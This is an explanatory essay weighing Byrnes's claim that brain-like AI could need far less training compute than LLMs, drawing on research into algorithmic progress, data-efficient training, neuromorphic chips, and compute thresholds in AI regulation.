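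Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this saving came from by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together implies that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

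The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend, they estimated a 77-fold advantage at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and a 352-fold advantage for even an early style of transformer at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The switch to Chinchilla scaling multiplied this by 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the estimated total to 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of that total.

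These extrapolations go far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. Still, the biggest change of architecture on record seems to have reduced computation by a factor of several hundred at most. Byrnes's claim requires a reduction by a factor of 1,000 compared with GPT-4, in a machine that could also do far more, so the reduction at equal ability would have to be even larger.

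Byrnes answers that each kind of algorithm has its own relationship between computation and performance. LSTMs and transformers already follow different curves, so the curves for LLMs aren't evidence about a very different learner. That is a fair reason not to rule out a large saving in computation, but to argue that we should expect one, Byrnes has to rely on the brain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes also draws a more favourable lesson from the same history. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018. Nanochat, a small modern model, illustrates this. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and training it costs $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks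 down roughly as follows:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |

If researchers get close to the limits of an approach soon after they find it, a brain-like algorithm should become efficient quickly too, which would answer Greenblatt. Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and mentions that he has never trained an LLM.

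The results from Gundlach and colleagues also suggest a difficulty for him. In a small experiment, the transformer looked about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM, and its much larger advantage appeared only with more compute. If a brain-like algorithm behaves the same way, researchers working with toy models might find it without noticing. That could help explain why nobody has discovered one, but it would also make a small group less likely to do so. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes more generally that such effects are weak evidence against forecasting future progress from the past rate.

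Another common objection is that if a much better algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. A fairly simple algorithm could likewise stay undiscovered. Others expect LLMs to discover the new kind of AI. Byrnes thinks they will be only a helpful research tool, though AI's mathematical results in 2026 make a larger role more plausible. He adds that even if LLMs did make the discovery, his main concern would still be what happens after it.

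### Ordinary methods are getting cheaper too

LLMs will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for an alternative. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

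These are prices for running models, and they include profit margins, or losses that investors cover. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and found that about a threefold improvement a year remained. Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If that is right, the cheap model still depends on an expensive one, so the cost of training from scratch needn't have fallen as fast.

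Estimates for training vary more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A critic replied in the comments that this result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, the critic expected a rate close to earlier estimates of about threefold. Large savings do happen, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, against 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek did this by improving familiar techniques, such as using only part of the network for each token.

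Even at threefold a year, ordinary progress would cut the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years, or by about 2028. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. By the time it arrives, training a model of GPT-4's ability with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute may no longer be remarkable. Using that little compute to train an AI that can found a company unaided would still be remarkable if LLMs couldn't do that with any amount of compute.

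Capable open models already run on a gaming GPU, but their developers trained them on large clusters. Nobody has yet trained a model of that breadth from scratch on a single GPU.

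## Does learning from less data mean using less computation?

Byrnes's one-GPU argument relies partly on the fact that people learn from little experience. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A sample-efficient machine might seem bound to need less computation too, but the rule of thumb for training compute shows why it might not. If a developer trains several networks and goes through the same text many times, the rule becomes:

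training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × different tokens × passes over them × number of networks

Using a tenth of the text saves computation only if the other factors together grow less than tenfold. AXIOM, for example, usually learned more than BBF from each step of play but took longer to run.

### How much language does a child hear?

In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported that young American children in day-long recordings heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. That is roughly 4.4 million words a year, or 5.8 million tokens if three words make four tokens.

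Companies rarely publish how many tokens they used to train the leading models of 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was trained on about 15.6 trillion. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a public dataset of 24 trillion tokens of web text, so a large model from 2026 was probably trained on at least as many tokens as Llama.

| Age | Words heard | In tokens | Llama's training text compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
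| 3 | 13 million | 18 million | 890,000 times as much |
| 12 | 53 million | 70 million | 220,000 times as much |
| 20 | 88 million | 117 million | 130,000 times as much |

The later rows assume the rate stays the same and leave out reading. Reading for an hour a day at 200 words a minute would add 4.4 million words a year, which would halve the ratio for those years but hardly change the overall comparison.

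A bigger omission is data other than language. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes alone than an LLM takes in during training. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, the total is about 10^14 bytes. Llama's training text, at four bytes a token, comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes. But most of what the eyes send is nearly the same from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be essential to learning language from so few words, though touch and hearing may partly replace it.

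Children also learn from the responses to what they do. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it, and one who calls a cow a dog may hear the right word at once. An LLM gets no such responses in its first stage of training, because the text is the same whatever the model does.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues announced in *Call for Papers* (2023), asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard text includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. These are the winners of the 100-million-word track:

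| Year | Winner | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer learns how much to use the output of every earlier layer |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | The network learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks |
| 2025, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | The network learns to restore text with words missing |
| 2025, similarity to people | CLASS-IT | The network gets further training on following instructions |

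The tests changed from year to year, so the winners' original scores aren't comparable. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules, and its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for that year's winner. The progress was in the 10-million-word track, where a model whose training focuses on the words it predicts least accurately scored 58.3, a point above the best GPT-BERT.

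*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This is strong evidence that a network can learn most of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters. But the models couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Earlier research had found that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times BabyLM's limit. Models of this size were also well short of children at noticing when someone's answer is unhelpful or irrelevant.

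BabyLM has tried adding some of what text leaves out. In one track, models also learned from captioned pictures, and no entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' baseline. In another, a larger model could correct or grade a small model's writing, but no entry beat the best text-only models. These results are weak evidence about children, because few teams entered either track and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for objects a child can pick up.

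*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules for the newest BabyLM round, which added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The organisers don't seem to have published official results yet. One entrant's page on FriendliAI gives a multilingual score of about 45 to 47, against 38.86 for the best baseline. In a separate contest with Chinese text, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the top two of 18 systems were of a type usually trained to fill in blanks.

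In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to do better, often by going over the same text many times. From 2025 the organisers limited training to about ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times and partly to limit the advantage of rich groups. Under that limit, the two text-only tracks no longer showed a strong link between computation and score.

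The organisers chose not to limit FLOP, and noted that entries probably use less computation than a child does. An estimate for the larger GPT-BERT supports this. The model has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in all, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain running at Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s would do that much computation in a little over three hours.

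### Buying data with computation

This trade matters to developers because the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation they use for pre-training grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The researchers therefore asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation.

The obvious approach is to repeat the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. After more passes, the network starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. A bigger network didn't solve the problem. With ordinary settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

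Much stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, solved the problem. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep causing training to increase it. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. With that change, each larger network they tried did better than the smaller ones.

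They gained more from an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starts whose predictions are averaged. Suppose network A gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, while network B does the reverse. The loss for a word is −ln(probability), so each network has an average loss of 1.41. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.35 for both words, for a loss of 1.05. The ensemble does better than either network alone because the two networks make different mistakes.

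The best single network matched what the standard method would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text. Five such networks together matched what it would have achieved with 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size.

An ensemble also takes more computation to run, since every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues had eight small networks generate text, then trained one network of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run, though training it required further computation.

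In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6%, while one network trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the training on the smaller dataset was adjusted to update the weights after smaller batches of text. That adjustment had already raised the score on that dataset from 30.6% to 34.5% with no extra operations.

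### Ten times less text

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this research into an open contest. Everyone gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March, an ensemble of ten networks did as well as ordinary training on a billion tokens. The ensemble took about 44 hours to train on 16 H100 GPUs.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a similar result with eight networks of 1.8 billion parameters, each of which went over the text 32 times. The comparison below assumes, for simplicity, that the ordinary network has the same size and reads its text once:

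| | Ordinary training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Networks × passes | 1 × 1 | 8 × 32 |
| Tokens processed | 1 billion | 25.6 billion |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Loss on new text | 3.046 | 3.048 |
| Networks to run for each answer | 1 | 8 |

By this estimate, training the ensemble took a tenth of the text but about 26 times the compute. The actual increase in compute was larger, because the ordinary networks were smaller and the ensemble's networks ran some layers several times in the second half of training.

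Mandal and colleagues then found a way to make an ensemble with less computation. They train one or a few networks rather than training every one from scratch, save a copy after every two passes, and push the network toward a different solution before saving the next. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. This method, q0, matched the eight networks with 56 passes instead of 256. Each pass takes more computation, so q0 probably reduces the number of operations by closer to threefold than the 4.6-fold reduction in passes.

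Converting their other losses in the same way shows how quickly the price of saving data rises:

| Method | Passes in total | Equivalent to ordinary training on |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 230 million tokens |
| One network | 4 | 400 million tokens |
| Eight networks | 256 | 1 billion tokens |
| q0 | 256 | 1.2 billion tokens |
| q0 | 960 | 1.3 billion tokens |

The first fourfold saving in data takes little extra computation, since four passes over 100 million tokens process no more text than one pass over 400 million. The eight networks needed 64 times as many passes to get from a fourfold saving to a tenfold one. With q0, nearly four times as many passes then raised the saving only from twelvefold to thirteenfold.

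Other methods may extend this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a network could keep learning from the same text for hundreds of passes if they altered the text on each pass, for example by hiding words or having the network predict from right to left (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*).

### Does the brain make the same trade?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that a person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only a few billion seconds. On this view, the brain learns from little data because it uses an enormous network to get as much as it can out of each experience. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 39 tokens per parameter, while the Slowrun ensemble had 144 parameters per token. A 12-year-old has over a million synapses for every token heard.

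The brain may also have counterparts to the other methods. It replays old experience during sleep, which resembles making extra passes over training data. If Hawkins is right that thousands of cortical columns each model the same object and then vote, the cortex works somewhat like an ensemble.

The trade would explain why the brain's saving in data is so much larger than its saving in computation. Llama trained on about 220,000 times as many tokens as a child has heard by age 12. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the child's brain has done about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP by then, a thousandth of the computation used to train Llama. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, it has done as much computation as Llama's training. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, but a child may use what it sees and does to work out what words mean.

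The contests suggest that size and repetition can't fully explain the 220,000-fold gap. Known methods reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten before the gains flatten, and Kim and colleagues' extrapolation gives a factor of only about five even with unlimited computation. Something else would have to account for most of the gap, such as a head start from evolution, the other senses or a better learning rule. Many synapses may also store duplicate information, which would make the brain's effective size much smaller.

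If the hypothesis is even partly right, it weakens Byrnes's guess that a program could skip 99% of the computation in a simulation of neurons. Some of the computation that looks wasteful might be what lets people learn from so few examples. A program that skipped it might need more experience than a person does, and processing that experience would use some of the computation it had saved.

### Flapping Airplanes

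Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, is trying to build AI that learns from far less data. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith in late 2025. The company estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, and it may replace gradient descent altogether. It raised $180 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, as Stanciuc reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

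*Better Wings*, by the Flapping Airplanes investor GV, presents the company as an alternative to ever larger computers and predicts that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". However, in an interview that TBPN Digest summarises in *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Smith suspects that sample-efficient models may be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, because the brain seems to use more computation per token than current models do. The company planned to spend most of its first $180 million on computation.

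Asher Spector told Bloomberg that the company also wants to get more out of each chip, and it is writing its own software for Nvidia's GPUs to do so. That would save money whether or not the models learn from less data. In January the founders said they would release some of their research soon, but the company has no product and doesn't seem to have published any results.

### When the two savings go together

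Learning from less data most clearly saves computation in reinforcement learning, because the learner uses computation to produce its own data. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing games, so a program that needed half as many games, with the same computation per move, would have needed about half the compute. The same applies to an LLM that writes thousands of long attempts at a problem to find out which succeed. As developers put more of their computation into this kind of training, sample efficiency will save more of it.

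With text that already exists, a method saves both data and computation only if it learns more from each token without needing a much larger network or many more passes over the text. Better choice of text can achieve this, as can better designs and settings, or built-in knowledge that fits the task, such as Monty's geometry. In one of Slowrun's tracks, entrants get the same 100 million tokens and at most an hour on eight H100s. Between February and April 2026, they reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195. Ordinary training would need about 390 million tokens to reach the first loss and about 610 million to reach the second. The running time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes.

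## How much can brain-like hardware save?

A better algorithm can reduce the number of operations a task needs. Better hardware can reduce the energy that each operation takes, even if the algorithm stays the same. The two effects multiply:

energy = number of operations × energy per operation

At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, or about 22,000 megawatt-hours if every H100 drew its maximum of 700 watts. That is roughly 6,000 times as much. How much of this gap comes from hardware depends on how fast the brain computes, which nobody knows:

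| If the brain performs | Llama's training used this many times the operations | and this many times the energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6,000 | 1 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes's upper bound) | 600 | 10 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 60 | 100 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.6 | 10,000 |

If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, brain-like hardware would save little power. At an H100's peak efficiency, that much computation would take about 70 watts, not far above Flourish's target of 50. If the top of Carlsmith's range is right instead, the brain's whole advantage would come from its hardware.

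### Where a GPU's energy goes

Most of the energy goes into moving numbers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from main memory can take about 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding them takes 0.02. Multiplying takes more energy than adding, and *MAR* (2026), a paper on an efficient language model, assumes 3.7 picojoules per multiplication, a figure from an older generation of chips. Even with that figure, fetching one number takes about 175 times as much energy as multiplying it.

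This matters a great deal for LLMs, because the chip has to fetch every active weight to produce a single token. GPUs reduce the energy per token by serving many users at once, so that they share each fetch. If 100 users share a fetch that takes 650 picojoules, each use takes 6.5 picojoules. GPUs also have memory that is closer to the processor and takes less energy to read than ordinary main memory.

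Because synapses store their own weights, a brain only has to move spikes, but moving them still takes considerable energy. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

Twenty watts is also a lot for an animal. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the brain's energy use is remarkably stable whatever it is doing. It therefore does not save energy mainly by switching off. The paper suggests that the brain uses quiet periods for background work so that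 later processing needs less energy.

### How a spiking neuron works

Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the processing units and usually run spiking networks. The standard model of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. At each step, some of the neuron's voltage leaks away and new input adds to the rest:

new voltage = λ × old voltage + input

Here λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains. If the new voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage returns to 0. With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 10, a neuron might behave like this:

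| Step | Input | Voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 + 5 = 9 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 | |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 × 7.2 + 5 = 10.76 | Spike, then reset to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | |

Three inputs close together make the neuron fire. If they were ten steps apart, nearly all the voltage from each would leak away before the next arrived, and the neuron would not fire.

Spikes save work in two ways. A neuron that doesn't fire sends nothing, so the chip can skip all its connections. And because a spike is just a 1, the chip can add the connection's weight without multiplying.

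Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs. An ordinary network does a million multiplications and a million additions, which take 4.6 microjoules by the figures in *MAR*. If 31% of the inputs fire, a spiking network does 310,000 additions at 0.9 picojoules each, or about 0.28 microjoules. That is a 16-fold saving, but it excludes the energy used to access memory. If each weight also had to come from main memory at 650 picojoules, the totals would be about 655 and 202 microjoules, and the saving would shrink to about threefold. Spiking networks therefore need chips that store the weights locally.

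### Language models with spikes

The 31% share comes from SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted an existing transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, instead of training from scratch. They then trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, which they say took less than 2% of the usual computation. The resulting models performed comparably to other open models.

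The smaller model starts its answer to a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as a standard transformer. This speed comes from its attention layers, which either process a short stretch of text or keep a running summary, as BDH does. It doesn't require spikes. The spikes are meant to save energy, but *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes the first version's 40-fold saving as theoretical. The models ran on GPUs, where each neuron's spikes become a single whole number. Pan and colleagues also dropped the leak from their neurons, so on a GPU the result is close to an ordinary network with rounded numbers.

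*MAR* describes a spiking model with 1.4 billion parameters that scored about 58% on a set of reasoning tests, four points below the model it learned from. The model's energy saving is also a calculation. The researchers measured how often the neurons fired and multiplied that rate by an assumed energy for each operation.

*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a spiking model with a billion parameters used 575 millijoules, against 3,398 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and was almost as accurate (43.6% against 44.3%). But those scores seem to be averages over three commonsense tests on which guessing would score about 42%. On a separate test of yes-or-no questions, the best spiking version got 42% right, where guessing would get 50%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much energy a model needs for useful language skills.

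### A language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's chip. Nearly all its weights are −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so it adds where an ordinary model multiplies. It also keeps a running summary of the text, which each part of the chip can store locally.

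The researchers compared it with models on an H100 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. These are the energies per token in millijoules, with accuracy averaged over six language tests:

| Chip and model | Accuracy | Writing, at 500 tokens | Reading a 500-token prompt | Reading a 16,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 39.8% | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
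| H100, original version of that model | 39.6% | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 41.1% | 5,500 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Jetson, Qwen with 500 million parameters | 51.1% | 791 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used about a 25th of the energy that the H100 used for essentially the same model. The hardware saving is real in principle, but the test favored Loihi 2 because the H100 handled one request at a time and had to fetch every weight for each token. At 13.4 tokens a second, the H100 did useful arithmetic at about a hundred-thousandth of its peak speed. When it could process a long prompt in parallel, the H100 used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

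The Jetson is a fairer comparison for a device that serves one person. Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson, but the Qwen model on the Jetson was much more accurate. Qwen also used 16-bit numbers, and shorter ones would have reduced memory traffic. Loihi 2's speed and energy figures are estimates from a preliminary version, which Abreu and colleagues expect to improve. They checked the adapted model's accuracy on a GPU.

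### A fly's brain on twelve chips

A brain's wiring should suit this hardware better than a language model does. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) put a model of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They merged connections between the same two neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million.

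The fly's wiring is uneven, and one neuron receives input from 10,356 others, too many for the small memory in each of the chip's cores. Wang and colleagues had inputs with the same effect on a neuron share one memory entry, so no neuron needed more than 165 entries. This works only if the weights stay fixed, so the simulated fly can't learn.

In the main test, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar and recorded which others fired. The firing rates mostly matched those from Brian 2, a standard simulator that runs on conventional computers. The researchers traced the remaining differences to approximations they had made to fit the chip. They then made all the neurons fire at random to see how activity affects speed. This is how long each system took to simulate one second:

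| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Loihi 2's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 82× |
| 0.5 | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54× |
| 5 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11× |
| 40 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4× |

The paper's highest figure, about 350-fold, comes from a version of the sugar test with time steps ten times as long. The pattern in the table is more informative than that figure, because it shows that Loihi 2's advantage is largest at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which is Carlsmith's range for the human brain, and nearly disappears when neurons fire often.

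Wang and colleagues measured time but not energy, and didn't compare Loihi 2 with a GPU. Their experiment shows that the chip is good at simulating a sparse brain, but the simulated brain didn't do any task that people use AI systems for.

### Ten thousand times fewer calculations

In July 2026 researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Illinois Chicago described a device modelled on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that the device needs 10,000 times fewer calculations than conventional AI. The researchers tested it on spotting irregular heartbeats in recordings of the heart's electrical activity, not on controlling movement.

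The device is a memtransistor, a single component that both stores and processes information. In one mode its response to a repeated signal gradually grows, and in the other it starts strong and fades. The two responses balance while the signal is routine, and the system reacts only when an unexpected signal upsets that balance. The system detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a beat, more than twice as fast as a standard transformer given the same data.

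The researchers measured how individual memtransistors responded to electrical pulses and then simulated a network of them. They did not build the whole detector or report its energy use. In 2023 the same laboratory estimated a 100-fold energy saving on a simpler classification task, according to Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026).

The 10,000-fold figure depends heavily on what the device is compared with. A transformer does far more computation than heartbeat monitoring needs, and a small conventional program that ignored routine beats might avoid most of the same calculations. The ratio also doesn't apply to work in which nearly every input is new, such as reading a contract. Unlike a real cerebellum, the device can't yet learn to ignore a surprise that keeps recurring.

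Other good results also come from narrow tasks. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotional states from brain waves in 18 microseconds, using one-fortieth of the energy of standard networks. A wearable sensor that runs all day on a small battery could benefit greatly from this saving.

### Why GPUs are still ahead

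Spiking networks are hard to train. If a neuron's voltage is 9 and its threshold is 10, a slightly larger weight might raise the voltage to 9.1, but the neuron still doesn't fire. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no indication that the change was in the right direction. Lee and Hosangadi list this problem among the main limits of spiking networks, along with lower accuracy when there are few neurons. Developers can replace the sudden jump between not firing and firing with a smooth curve during training. They can also train an ordinary network and convert it, as Pan and colleagues did, but then GPUs still do most of the learning.

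Memory is another limit. Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores, each with 128 kilobytes for connections, for a total of about 16 megabytes. The largest system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and therefore about 18 gigabytes, while a single H100 has 80 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 26,000 Loihi 2 chips. Keeping weights beside the processor saves energy, but this kind of memory takes up much more chip space per byte.

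The software is also immature. Wang and colleagues had to translate the fly model through a second simulator and write their own procedure for dividing it among 1,440 cores. GPU tools have had many years of investment, and AI developers have chosen designs that suit GPUs, mostly ones that multiply large grids of numbers.

Saving electricity may not save much money, either. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 running at full power uses 7 cents of electricity an hour and rents for around $3. A chip that used no electricity but had the same other costs would be only about 2% cheaper to use, or a little more if savings on cooling are included. Lower power use matters more where a battery or the local power supply limits computing.

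TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* says neuromorphic chips are unlikely to replace GPUs in data centres. Paul Detterer of the Belgian research centre imec told an audience in 2026 that the centre's first spiking chips were very efficient but had few uses, according to IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026). His team now combines specialised circuits with more flexible ones, which use more energy but can run a wider range of models.

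Zador and colleagues argue that wider use of the chips requires algorithms designed for sparse events from the start, rather than dense models pruned afterwards. They also describe spikes that carry larger numbers, which would help engineers move precise models onto such chips. Finally, they propose stacking memory and processors in three dimensions, which sparse computation should make easier because it produces less heat.

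Zador and colleagues' goal for the next 10 to 20 years is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters while drawing less than a kilowatt. They estimate that training a frontier model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours. If that takes 100 days, the cluster draws about 21 megawatts, so the new machine would have to be more than 20,000 times as efficient. No efficiency gain measured on Loihi 2 comes near that, and they accept that reaching it would take all of their proposals together.

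### Do the savings need a new theory of intelligence?

The savings from brain-like hardware don't support the necessity thesis, because statistical models could benefit from them too. The language model on Loihi 2 learned to predict text by gradient descent, and SpikingBrain started out as an ordinary transformer. If such models come to run efficiently on neuromorphic chips, that will be a success for statistical learning as much as for brain-inspired engineering.

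A new theory could still make the hardware more valuable. Cannell's estimate was up to 100 times higher than Byrnes's partly because GPUs waste computation on inactive connections. If someone finds a brain-like algorithm as sparse as the cortex, a chip like Loihi 2 might avoid much of that waste, as it did with the fly. But Byrnes's claim that AGI needs a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about the number of operations, and using less energy per operation doesn't change that number.

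## What would cheap AGI mean for forecasts and regulation?

If Byrnes is right, someone who knew how could train human-level AGI with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. Renting H100s for this at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,000 at peak speed and perhaps $40,000 at typical speeds. Many start-ups and university groups could afford that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most rules and proposals for governing advanced AI assume that only a few rich companies can build it.

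### Rules that count operations and chips

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules of this kind and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none on inference compute. The EU's threshold, chosen in 2023, already looks dated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the European Commission hadn't committed to changing it. Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

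Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something much stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone can keep outside monitored facilities. This is how Byrnes's hypothetical training run, on ten H100s, compares with these limits:

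| Rule | Limit | Byrnes's run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 1/500 of the limit |
| Draft treaty, ban on training | 10^24 FLOP | 1/50 of the limit |
| Draft treaty, training needs approval | 10^22 FLOP | Twice the limit |
| Draft treaty, chips need monitoring | More than 16 H100s | Under the limit |

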